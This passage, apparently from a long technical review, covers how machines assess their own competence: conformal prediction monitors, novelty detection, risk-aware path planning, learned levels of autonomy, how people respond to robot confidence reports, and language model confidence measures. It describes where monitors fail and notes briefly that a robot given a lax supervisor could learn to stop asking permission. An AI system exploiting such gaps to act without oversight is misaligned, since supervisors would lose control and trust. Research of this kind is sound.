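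The 1% limit applies to the average error rate over all inputs, not to the single-label predictions that the monitor accepts. With the distance score described above, 93.9% of the robot's sets had several labels and 0.9% of all sets were wrong. If all the errors fell among the other 6.1%, about 15% of those predictions would be wrong. The guarantee would still hold, but a supervisor who applied the 1% limit to accepted predictions would greatly underestimate their error rate.

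The error rate in a single test can also exceed the limit, because the guarantee holds on average over random choices of calibration and test data. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) reports an error rate of 2.1% for one speaker recognition setup with a limit of 1%.

### When conditions change

Suppose engineers calibrate a monitor in daylight, when 1% of correct labels score above 3. At dusk the images blur, and 20% of correct labels score above 3. The monitor still excludes every label that scores above 3, so it now omits the correct label 20% of the time. The ranking argument no longer applies, because the new images don't come from the same source as the calibration images.

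Some of these failures will trigger an alarm by producing an empty set or several labels. The dangerous inputs are those that closely resemble the wrong class, because they can get a single, confident label without triggering an alarm. This can happen when a rotated 1 lands near the average 2.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used p-values to detect the change itself. Their work had the same DARPA contract number. As with the surprise index, a 5% threshold on single values would cause about one false alarm a second at 20 frames per second, so their detector combines several p-values. One version multiplies together a factor of 0.5/√p for each p-value. This factor is 5 when p is 0.01 and 0.56 when p is 0.81. Ten p-values of 0.01 give a product of almost ten million, while a run of ordinary values tends to shrink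 the product. The detector itself averages over a family of such formulas.

The researchers tested the detector on a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. The car's network had trained on rain between 0 and 20 on the simulator's 100-point scale. In 200 runs, the detector caught all 92 with heavier rain, with an average delay of about a second or less. It raised a false alarm in at most two of the other 108, depending on the settings. In one run with heavy rain, the error in estimated distance reached almost 11 meters, and the car crashed. The average error in normal testing was 0.56 meters.

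Another response to changing conditions is to keep adjusting the error limit. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use *adaptive conformal prediction* for this. DARPA partly funded the work, under a later contract. The monitor predicts a range for a measure of safety, such as the distance to an obstacle, then checks whether the true value fell inside it:

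εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − missₜ)

Here ε is the target miss rate, εₜ is the limit at step t, γ sets how fast the limit adjusts, and missₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and γ to 0.005. Each miss then lowers the limit by 0.0045, which makes the next range more cautious, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so in the long run about one prediction in ten misses, however conditions change.

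This guarantee takes time to become useful. If the limit starts at ε, the average miss rate over T steps is at most ε + (ε + γ)/(Tγ). This bound is 115% after 20 steps, which is no limit at all, 20.5% after 200 steps, and about 11% after 2,000. The misses may also cluster where they do the most harm. In the researchers' tests, performance dropped suddenly in difficult places such as sharp corners. The monitor also needs the true value after each prediction, which a car that misreads a road sign may never get.

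### Hidden changes in a game of Monopoly

DARPA's SAIL-ON program (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) required machines to handle unfamiliar situations as well as notice them. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists eight levels of novelty that the program used: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Teams also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard to detect and accommodate.

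Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, set out definitions with funding from DARPA and the Army Research Office. A state of the world is new to an agent if it differs enough from every state the agent has experienced:

min D(w, w′) > δ

Here w′ is the new state, the minimum is over all earlier states w, D measures how different two states are for the task, and δ is a threshold. *Observation novelty* applies the same test to what the agent's sensors can detect. *Agent novelty* means the agent itself treats the input as new.

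Something can be new in the world without looking new to a machine's sensors, and vice versa. For example, a car's camera can't see that the brakes have worn, while a transmission glitch can make a familiar scene look new. Boult and colleagues also distinguish novelty from *regret*, which is how much worse an agent's action turns out than the best available one.

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) instead defines novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what an agent has experienced. It argues that if novelty depends on experience, two agents with different histories never face quite the same novelty, which makes the agents hard to compare. The environment-based definition is more convenient for testing because a tester can make one change and give it to every agent. However, a supervisor needs to know what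 is new to a particular machine.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent entered in SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests, which independent evaluators ran. Each trial had 100 games against three standard opponents. During one of the games, the evaluators introduced a single change, such as a different rent for a hotel or a new order of properties on the board, and kept it for the rest of the trial. The teams did not know the possible changes in advance.

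A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm earlier in the trial. Otherwise, an agent that always reported a change would have scored 100%. The rule is strict, since a detector with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game has only a 61% chance (0.99⁴⁹) of reaching a change in game 50 without one.

SAIL-ON also measured how long agents took to detect a change. In *NovPhy* (2023), which uses the program's measures in a physics game, the delay includes the task in which the agent notices the change, so the shortest possible delay is one task.

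These are some of the agent's Monopoly results:

| Change | Trials with a correct detection | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Attributes such as rents, medium | 90% | 94% |
| Representation, such as the order of properties, hard | 32% | 82% |
| New classes of objects or actions, hard | 48% | 29% |

The agent usually missed the hard changes in representation, yet it won slightly more often than in the ordinary game. It detected the new classes more often but won only 29% of those games, barely above the 25% expected with four equal players. No rival team detected more than 24% of the hard new classes, but one won 43% of its games.

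The agent's design may explain why it could cope with changes it didn't detect. It calculates the value of each move from the current state of the board, so it can account for an altered rent without detecting that the rent has changed. But a new type of action may require a calculation that the agent doesn't have.

Detecting a change can also be useful if it leads the agent to stop. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a simulated mission in which an agent gets 1 point for recognizing the novelty and completing the mission, half a point for understanding the novelty just well enough to justify aborting, and 0 for failing.

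### What each method can promise

The methods offer different kinds of assurance:

| Method | Promise | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | None | Nothing forces its evidence to be low for unfamiliar inputs |
| Conformal prediction set | Omits the correct label at most ε of the time, on average | Conditions must match those of calibration |
| Conformal alarm on single inputs | Flags at most about ε of familiar inputs | No minimum detection rate for unfamiliar ones |
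| Adaptive conformal prediction | Miss rate approaches ε over a long run | Says little about the first few steps and needs the true values |
| SAIL-ON agent | None, only a test record | The record covers only the changes tested |

No row includes a claim to catch every unfamiliar input, and no method could do so in general. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains that perfect detection is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, for example when a photo taken at dusk is identical to one taken in a tunnel by day.

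### Novelty and likely failure

Even a perfect novelty detector would not necessarily predict failure. It would mislead a supervisor when the machine handled an unfamiliar input well or a familiar one badly.

| | Handled well | Handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A stop sign in daylight | SRI's StarCraft agent with tanks, which it had apparently never learned to use |
| Unfamiliar | The Monopoly board with its properties rearranged | The braking car in heavy rain |

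In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos found that many unfamiliar inputs were harmless. They ran 105 simulations in which lines had been painted on the road to misdirect a self-driving car. The detector correctly flagged the altered road in all 105, but the car crashed in only 69, so treating each alarm as a prediction of a crash would have been wrong about a third of the time.

Machines also fail on familiar inputs, and a novelty detector is not designed to flag those errors. The wall-following robot's classifier, for example, was wrong on 13.2% of ordinary test data. Suppose a machine fails on 30 of 100 unfamiliar images and 45 of 900 familiar ones. The failure rate is six times as high for the unfamiliar images (30% against 5%), but a supervisor who checks only those will catch 30 of the 75 failures and find nothing wrong with the other 70 images checked.

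Whether a novelty is harmful depends on the machine as well as on the input. Two groups studied a cart that has to keep a pole upright. Boult and colleagues used a near-optimal controller, which did just as well when they made reasonable changes to gravity or the length of the pole. Lin and colleagues used a small neural network, which coped on average with changes in the pole's mass but tended to do worse as gravity increased. In many of Lin and colleagues' settings, the cart's motion became very different from its motion in training, but its safety margin stayed high.

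Recent research on image classifiers reaches a similar conclusion. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes detectors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty or internal features. A familiar image can be ambiguous, and a familiar class can contain unusual examples, so neither high uncertainty nor an unusual representation means that an image comes from a new source. The researchers argue that larger models, more data and explicit estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not solve this problem.

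*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows why a single novelty score is a poor guide to risk. Several detectors scored both flipped images and images altered to fool a classifier as close to familiar ones, and scored butterflies and handwritten digits as more novel. A mirror image of a truck is usually harmless, but an image altered to fool a classifier is meant to cause mistakes.

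Detectors may also need retesting whenever a network changes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one type of network. Performance depended strongly on the combination of detector and training method, and was related to the network's accuracy in a complex way. The study also examines an earlier suggestion that detectors often confuse misclassified familiar images with unfamiliar ones. Flagging such familiar images would count as an error in a novelty test, but it would help a supervisor who wants to know when the network is wrong.

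The tests themselves can be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911.

A novelty alarm is still useful as a check on other forecasts. If a truck forecasts a 90% chance of success in a town unlike any in its records, the alarm shows the dispatcher that those records provide little support for the 90%, though not that the true chance is lower. This lack of support is the weakness in the second premise of CAML.

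Lin and colleagues propose predicting the failure directly. Their monitor forecasts a car's path over the next five steps and raises an alarm if the car may come too close to an obstacle. They tested it on a simulated car that steers using 21 laser distance readings, five of which were missing. With adaptive conformal prediction alone, the monitor caught 56% of safety violations, no more than with ordinary conformal prediction.

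After further training on cases it had predicted badly, the monitor caught 94% of violations, and 24% of its alarms were false. On a racetrack with up to five other cars instead of one, the full method caught 98% of violations, but 41% of its alarms were false. The tests assumed that the monitor had exact positions for the car and all obstacles, so they do not cover failures in which the car's sensors miss an obstacle. The improvement with missing readings also required examples from the new conditions, which a machine does not have when it first encounters those conditions.

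## Acting on a machine's report about itself

A forecast or an alarm prevents a failure only if it changes what the machine or a person does. A delivery robot that predicts trouble in one corridor can take another. If there is no other corridor, the robot needs help from a person, who may not believe the warning.

### Routing around predicted failures

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that makes the detour automatically. The robot judges distances by stereo vision, which compares the images from two cameras set side by side. Blank walls and reflective surfaces can mislead this method. DARPA partly funded the work, and most of the researchers were at UT Austin and UMass Amherst, two partners in the CAML project that UT Austin announced in 2020.

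The planner uses a map of places connected by routes, each with an expected travel time and an estimated risk of failure. It looks for the path with the lowest expected cost, including recovery from failures. In a new building, every route starts with the same small estimated risk, and the robot revises these estimates as it drives.

Neural networks supply the revisions in two stages. One network examines small patches of the camera image and predicts where the distance estimates will be wrong. A depth camera supplied the true distances during training, so the network needed no human labels. A second model receives the patches rated more likely wrong than right and predicts whether they will lead to a navigation failure. Misjudging the distance to a wall off to the side may be harmless, but the same error straight ahead could cause a crash. One part of this model processes all the suspect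 patches together in their original positions, and another processes each patch alone. The software accepts a warning only if both parts support it.

A single network could predict failures directly from images, but crashes are rare, so it would have few examples to learn from. Rabiee and colleagues trained such a network for comparison. It did about as well as their two-stage method in the simulated city where both were trained, but significantly worse in a new one.

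The planner uses *log-odds* to combine a new prediction about a route with the robot's existing estimate. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50% and negative when p is lower.

lₜ = ln(p/(1 − p)) + lₜ₋₁ − l₀

Here p is the latest predicted probability of failure, lₜ₋₁ is the route's previous log-odds and l₀ is its starting log-odds. Subtracting l₀ keeps the starting risk from being counted twice.

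Suppose every route starts with a 5% risk, so l₀ is −2.94. On the robot's first trip down a short corridor, a shiny wall leads to a predicted risk of 30%, or −0.85 in log-odds. The new value is −0.85 − 2.94 + 2.94 = −0.85, so the estimate rises to 30%. A second trip gives the same prediction, so the new value is −0.85 − 0.85 + 2.94, or about 1.25, and the estimate rises to 78%.

If the corridor takes 60 seconds, a detour takes 120 seconds and a failure costs another 200, the planner compares these expected costs:

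| Estimated risk in the corridor | Corridor | Detour (5% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 + 10 = 70 s | 130 s |
| 30% | 60 + 60 = 120 s | 130 s |
| 78% | 60 + 156 = 216 s | 130 s |

The robot keeps using the corridor after one warning and switches to the detour after two.

Two predictions of 30% combine to give 78% because each is far above the 5% the robot started with, and the formula treats them as independent evidence. Predictions made from the same cameras viewing the same wall are not independent, so 78% is probably too high. The software averages its predictions over successive frames, which reduces this problem within a trip but not between trips.

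The rule may also let a false warning keep the robot out of a good corridor indefinitely. A camera-based prediction enters the update only if it exceeds a threshold, and Rabiee and colleagues use the same symbol for this threshold as for the starting risk. If the two are equal, the camera's predictions can raise a route's risk but never lower it.

### How a 70% predictor completed 97% of its tasks

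The researchers compared their planner with one that learns only from its own past failures on each route. They used a wheeled robot in a maze and on one floor of a building, and a simulated car in a city. All three environments were new to the robot.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with failure prediction | Completed by learning from past failures | Catastrophic failures avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
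| Maze | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5, against 3 of 5 |
| Building | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9, against 5 of 9 |
| Simulated city | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15, against 9 of 15 |

A catastrophic failure is one that ends the task even if a person helps, such as a collision. The simpler planner learns to avoid a place only after failing there, even when the failure is a collision. Including failures that a person could fix, the simpler planner failed 17 times in the simulated city and the predicting planner failed three times.

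The real-robot results are encouraging but small. The planners differed by three tasks in the maze and four in the building, and a standard exact test gives p-values of 0.21 and 0.11. The gap of 14 tasks in the simulated city is much harder to attribute to chance. Even with its detours, the predicting planner took about as long on average in simulation as a planner that knew the true failure risks in advance.

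Warnings are hard to check when the robot acts on them, so Rabiee and colleagues ran a separate test in which the simulated car drove every route 50 times regardless of the predictions. The software correctly predicted failures only a little over 70% of the time.

The planner can complete 97% of trips with a predictor that is only 70% accurate, because many trips never pass a hazard and the planner avoids a route after failing on it. But most prediction errors involved a cause of failure that looked very different from the training examples, so the planner protects least against unfamiliar hazards. The second premise of CAML has the same weakness.

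### Choosing a level of autonomy

A robot with no safe detour can ask for help, but a robot that constantly asks is of little use. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) let the robot learn how much human involvement each action needs. The National Science Foundation and an industrial laboratory supported this work.

| Level of autonomy | What the person does |
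|---|---|
| 0: None | Carries out the action |
| 1: Verified | Approves or refuses the action beforehand |
| 2: Supervised | Watches and overrides if necessary |
| 3: Unsupervised | Nothing |

The robot records approvals, refusals and overrides, estimates how likely each is in a given situation, and chooses the level of autonomy with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 units if a person opens a door, 1 if the robot opens it and 3 for asking permission. If the person approves 90% of requests, the average penalty for asking is 3 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.9, so the robot should ask. If the person approves only 20%, the average is 11.2, so the robot should leave the door to the person without asking.

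Opening the door unsupervised would carry a penalty of only 1 unit. But a robot that experiments with its own level of autonomy could do serious damage, so Basich and colleagues require it to get a person's permission before it tries a level that its current rules forbid. They call this *gated exploration*.

Basich and colleagues define the robot's competence as the most efficient level of autonomy it would choose if it knew exactly how the person would respond. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a follow-up, stresses that this describes the human and the robot as one system. It differs from competence as the ability to meet a standard. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that can open every door in the building has low competence in their sense if its supervisor refuses to let it try. A supervisor who approves everything makes a more dangerous mistake, because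 a poor robot could learn to stop asking.

The robot may also misread good feedback. In one example, a robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and it cannot tell the two types apart. A careful supervisor approves only the push doors, so the answers look random to the robot. If half the doors are push doors, asking costs 8.5 units with the figures above, so the robot will keep asking at every door. A robot that could recognize push doors would open those itself and leave the rest to the person.

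In a simulated campus delivery task, the robot asked for approval on 45.8% of its actions in the first run. By run 150, it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and left the other 12.5% to a person. It needed about 275 responses from a simulated supervisor to reach nearly the best level of autonomy in every situation it could still encounter. No real people took part. The best level is the one that best fits the supervisor's responses, which is not necessarily the safest.

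In another simulation, a car had to pull into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It could stop and ask before pulling out, but once in the lane it could not, and it relied on a person to override it. Basich and colleagues did not model the handover, which may be the hardest part for a real car because the driver has to understand the situation and take the wheel within seconds.

### Which assumption has failed?

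A person who has to take over from a machine will want to know why it can't do the task. The Navy-funded SUCCESS project brought several universities together to study how robots can assess and communicate their own proficiency. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Robot Self-Assesment (MURI)* describes the goal as robots that can estimate whether a task is feasible and give a reason for accepting or refusing it.

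*Assumption-alignment tracking*, a method from the project, suits this goal. A robot using it checks whether the assumptions behind its decision-making software hold, and uses the results to estimate how well it will do (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023, *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*). A program for picking up a block, for example, might assume that the camera can see the block, that the arm can reach it and that the gripper has closed around it.

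If the arm fails, the record can show that the gripper closed on nothing, which is more useful to a person than "low confidence". Israelsen and colleagues' self-confidence indicators, by contrast, summarize many assumptions. But designers have to write down the assumptions that the record tracks, so it will miss any they did not realize they were making.

A broken assumption also may not change the outcome of a task. A robot may drift off its predicted path and still arrive on time. Conlon and colleagues objected that an earlier version of the method monitored deviations from design assumptions but did not predict whether they would change the outcome. In Cao, Crandall and Goodrich's *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, a second model uses four features to check the first model's estimates. The second model distinguished successes from failures well, even when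 the first model's estimates did so much less well.

In *iAm.md* (2026), an AI agent uses a document describing a robot to build a tool that assesses whether the robot can carry out a request. When an attempt fails, the agent adds a check for the assumption that was wrong and keeps it for later requests. With the document, the agent completed its task in 50 minutes, and 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp an object succeeded. Without it, all 19 attempts failed and the agent ran out of time at 110 minutes. A changed request then took 94.5 minutes, so keeping the checks did not make the next job quick. The robot also has to fail at least once for each new check.

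### Supervisors with and without reports

In the truck delivery experiment described earlier, each of the 255 online supervisors made 40 decisions. Canceling a delivery carried a light penalty, so they could not do well by always canceling. Some saw a report on the likely outcome, some saw a report on the quality of the truck's planning software, some saw both, and some saw neither.

The two published summaries differ on which reports helped. According to Israelsen and Ahmed, seeing either report or both had a strong positive effect on participants' scores, a weaker effect on trust and a negligible effect on decision time. Israelsen and colleagues say only the group that saw both reports performed significantly better. The difference matters to a designer who has room for only one number on a display. Neither summary gives effect sizes.

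The experiment also doesn't show that people need an *accurate* report. Participants without reports judged the map by themselves, and a crude hint, such as the distance between the truck and the gang, might have helped them too. A stricter test would compare accurate reports with worthless ones that look the same.

### Reports chosen at random

*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* included such reports. In this online study, 155 participants guided a simulated robot across a grid with obstacles, craters and debris. Craters ended the task, and debris made the robot stray when it drove itself. Participants saw only the area near the robot and areas it had already explored. They could switch between manual and automatic control at any time, or abort.

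For some participants, the robot reported its computed confidence with a label from "very bad" to "very good". For others, it picked a label at random. Everyone also did some tasks without any report. The robot's driving also varied between participants. For some it followed its best plan, and for others it made a random move about half the time.

The payment scheme gave participants a reason to use the reports. They started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each manual move. They lost 3 points on a manual trip of 30 moves, the same as for aborting, and no points for automatic driving unless it failed. A careful driver who cared only about points should have let the robot drive the whole way if its chance of failure was below 60%, since 0.6 × 5 = 3, so a report that changed a participant's estimate from 10% to 30% would not have changed the best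 choice.

Teams failed significantly less often with computed reports than with none (χ² = 19.8, 904 tasks, p < 0.0001). The researchers call the effect moderate and report a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. But for a comparison of two conditions, Cramér's V is the square root of χ²/N, and √(19.8/904) is 0.15, which most researchers would call small. The quality of the robot's driving had a much larger effect, 0.36 by the same formula.

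Even the effect of 0.15 needs some caution. The 904 observations are tasks, not people, and tasks by the same person tend to resemble each other, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Participants also aborted missions more often when they had a report, so some of the reduction in failures came from missions that nobody completed, although giving up is sometimes the right decision.

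Trust did not rise significantly (p = 0.06 for ratings of the robot's capability and p = 0.25 for its reliability). If the groups were of similar size, the differences were about 0.13 and 0.05 standard deviations. Better driving raised the same ratings by 1.13 and 1.0 standard deviations, so people apparently judged the robot mostly by how well it drove.

Their use of the controls was less reassuring. The researchers measured how control was shared like this:

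Control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 6, the result is (24 − 6)/30 = 0.6. Participants took more control after "bad" and "very bad" reports and left more to the robot after better ones. But they tended to follow the reports whether or not the reports were accurate. Random labels could lead people to trust the robot on a dangerous map and waste effort on an easy one.

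The researchers did not include the random reports in their test of outcomes, so the study shows that people obey inaccurate reports but not how many failures this caused. *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (2022), a later paper by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed from the same group, also concerns reports in a navigation task. In a subsequent summary, the group wrote that the reports improved both performance and trust.

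Evidence from physical robots is much weaker. Israelsen and colleagues list the group's laboratory work with a wheeled robot as a human participant study with similar findings. But the robot's only supervisor was the paper's first author, and Conlon and colleagues write that full studies with human subjects are still needed. The very large effect sizes in that paper, up to 6.8 standard deviations on the real robot, measure how sharply the robot's model-quality score fell when something unexpected happened, not effects on people.

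### Over-reliance and alarm fatigue

The random-report study points to the risk of *over-reliance*, which means trusting a machine more than its performance justifies. Even a fairly good self-assessment can cause this. Suppose a supervisor catches 80 of every 100 failures by watching a robot constantly. The robot then gets a warning system that predicts 70 of every 100. If the supervisor keeps watching as before, and the two miss failures independently, together they will catch 94. If the supervisor looks up only after a warning, they will catch at most 70, fewer than the 80 the supervisor caught alone.

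In Rabiee and colleagues' tests, the missed failures mostly had unfamiliar causes, so a supervisor who relaxes between warnings would be least attentive when the robot met something new.

Alarm fatigue is the opposite problem, in which people stop responding because too many alarms are false. It is worst when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 trips would end in failure, and an engineer can choose between two settings for the alarm:

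| Setting | Failures flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 | 15% |
| Strict | 60 of 100 | 20 of 9,900 | 75% |

The sensitive alarm misses fewer failures, but the strict one prevents about three times as many if drivers respond to alarms about as often as the alarms have been correct. Under that rule, drivers act on only 14 of the 90 correct warnings at the sensitive setting and on 45 of the 60 at the strict one. Real drivers will not follow this rule exactly, so choosing the right setting requires measuring how people respond as well as how well the machine predicts.

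Graded reports may reduce both problems. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a report of "fair" confidence could prompt a supervisor to watch more closely without taking over. This gives the supervisor a low-effort way to respond to a weak warning, similar to the supervised level in Basich and colleagues' scheme.

### How people read stated confidence

A supervisor who has watched a robot for a month has some basis for discounting its reports, but someone who asks a language model about an unfamiliar subject often has only the wording of the answer to go on. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with the confidence of people who read its explanations. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident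 even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then adjusted the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The model therefore contained useful information about uncertainty that the default wording had not conveyed.

A machine's stated confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants made a series of decisions with advice from an AI system that displayed its confidence. Their self-confidence drifted towards the AI's confidence, and this persisted when they later worked alone. The drift did not depend on how accurate the participants were, but it was smaller when they received immediate feedback on their decisions.

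A person deciding who should do a task has to compare the machine's competence with their own. If an AI system's stated confidence of 90% raises the user's confidence in their own judgment from 60% to 75%, the user may overrule the system when they should have deferred. Immediate feedback helps, but it is often unavailable when people most need advice, such as in a decision whose outcome nobody will know for months.

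### An accurate report that people misread

*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2021) separates four steps that each need their own measurements: the robot assesses itself, it communicates the assessment, the person forms an understanding of the robot's proficiency, and the robot forms an understanding of the person's intentions and values. If an operator misreads an accurate report, the third step has failed even though the first succeeded.

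Such a report is useful to an engineer comparing two self-assessment methods, and DARPA chose to score CAML on this basis. But an operator deciding whether to send a robot across a minefield makes no better a decision with the report than without it.

The robot in the 155-person study used "fair" to mean an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, but an operator could easily take it to mean "acceptable". With the simplest indicator, 2p − 1, the same scale gives a "fair" rating to any chance of success between 37.5% and 62.5%, so a robot that is more likely to fail than to succeed could describe its confidence as fair. If trained operators regularly misunderstand a label like this, it makes more sense to change the label than to blame the operators.

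Letting people ask the machine questions could also help. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates a small humanoid robot that can discuss its abilities and performance before, during and after a task. An operator who is unsure what "fair" means could ask how likely the robot is to finish, or which step is most likely to go wrong. This was a proof of concept and does not show that such conversations improve decisions.

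Testers can measure misreading with the tools they already use on machines. After showing operators a report, they can ask how likely the robot is to succeed and score the answers against the results. If a robot reports 60% and succeeds 60% of the time, but operators who read the report expect 85%, the robot is well calibrated and its operators are overconfident by 25 percentage points. The 155-person study recorded trust ratings and control inputs but not such estimates, so its data can't be used to distinguish participants who understood a "good" report from those who just did what the word suggested.

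People can also make good decisions with an inaccurate report. If a robot always reports a 90% chance of success but succeeds 60% of the time, experienced operators may learn to subtract 30 points. But new operators will not know to do so. And if a software update fixed the robot's calibration, experienced operators would read an accurate 60% as 30% and leave a useful robot unused.

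## Whether language models know which questions they can answer

A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write more of it. People may ask it about anything from tax law to rodeo, so nobody can list its controlling conditions the way engineers can list many of those for a car's camera. Users therefore need a forecast of whether the model can answer their particular question.

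For a factual question, the competence standard is a correct answer. A model normally generates text partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Its actual competence on that question is the share of its answers that are correct.

### Four sources of confidence

Suppose someone asks a language model which US state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and it replies "It was Texas." The correct answer is Idaho. Researchers can look for the model's confidence in its answer in four places.

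A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. One way to measure its confidence is to multiply these *token probabilities*, which gives the probability of an exact wording. Another is *repeated sampling*, which means asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. A third is to train a predictor that estimates the chance that an answer is right from the network's *internal activations*. The fourth is *stated confidence*, the figure the model writes when asked how sure it is.

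| Source | What it measures here | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of the exact words "It was Texas" | 12% |
| Repeated sampling | Share of five answers that name Texas | 80% |
| Internal activations | Predicted chance that the model knows the answer | 18% |
| Stated confidence | The percentage the model writes | 95% |

The 18% comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The other three figures are made up, but such disagreements are possible because the methods measure different things. The probability of the exact wording is low partly because the model could also have written "Texas" or "The state of Texas." Sampling measures how consistent the model's answers are. The predictor has been trained on a record of right and wrong answers, while a stated percentage is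 only more text that the model generates.

Anyone who can use a model can estimate its confidence by sampling its answers or asking how confident it is, but other methods use token probabilities or activations, which companies often withhold. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that studies disagree about whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge partly because they use different methods.

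Even a single model's stated confidence can be more informative on some sets of questions than on others. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash twelve factual questions. The model stated 100% confidence on eleven and 95% on the other, but the automatic grader marked only eight answers right. (At least one of the four "errors" was a correct list of Nobel Prize winners with an extra middle initial.) A user who checked only answers with a stated confidence below 80% would have checked none of the twelve. On another 24 questions, the model's stated confidence tended to be higher when it was right, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Both samples are small.

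### The probability of knowing

Kadavath and colleagues studied two measures, one of which is *P(True)*. The model first proposes an answer, then sees the question and answer together and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". Without worked examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The measure improved when the model saw examples and, on short-answer tasks, also when it saw several of its own sampled answers before judging one of them.

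The second measure, *P(IK)*, short for "I know", is the model's estimate, before answering, of the probability that it knows the answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". They added an output to the network and trained it to predict the labels. The best forecast for such a question is 20/30, or 67%, which is also the model's actual competence on it.

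The largest model had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The researchers trained one version of its predictor on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, passage completion and programming:

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, all four | Brier score, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
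| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing word in a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Math word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-only results give mixed support to the second premise of CAML, that predictions hold in new conditions. On arithmetic, the predictor ranked questions very well but assigned them inaccurate probabilities. On passages, its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%, because its forecasts were uniformly low. Broader training fixed most of these problems. It also improved the ranking of word problems, which neither version of the predictor had trained on.

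The forecasts also depended on context. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the rodeo question raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%, although the predictor had been trained only on questions without articles. Hints for math problems also raised P(IK). Even hints that led to a wrong answer raised it somewhat, though less than good hints did.

A high chance of being right does not always indicate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, where random guessing succeeds about three quarters of the time. The meaning of P(IK) also varies between papers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses it for the share of 20 sampled answers that are right, while Kadavath and colleagues use it for a prediction of that share.

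### Semantic entropy

Training a P(IK) predictor requires many questions with known answers. *Semantic entropy*, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, needs none. It measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. The software samples several answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other. It then computes:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

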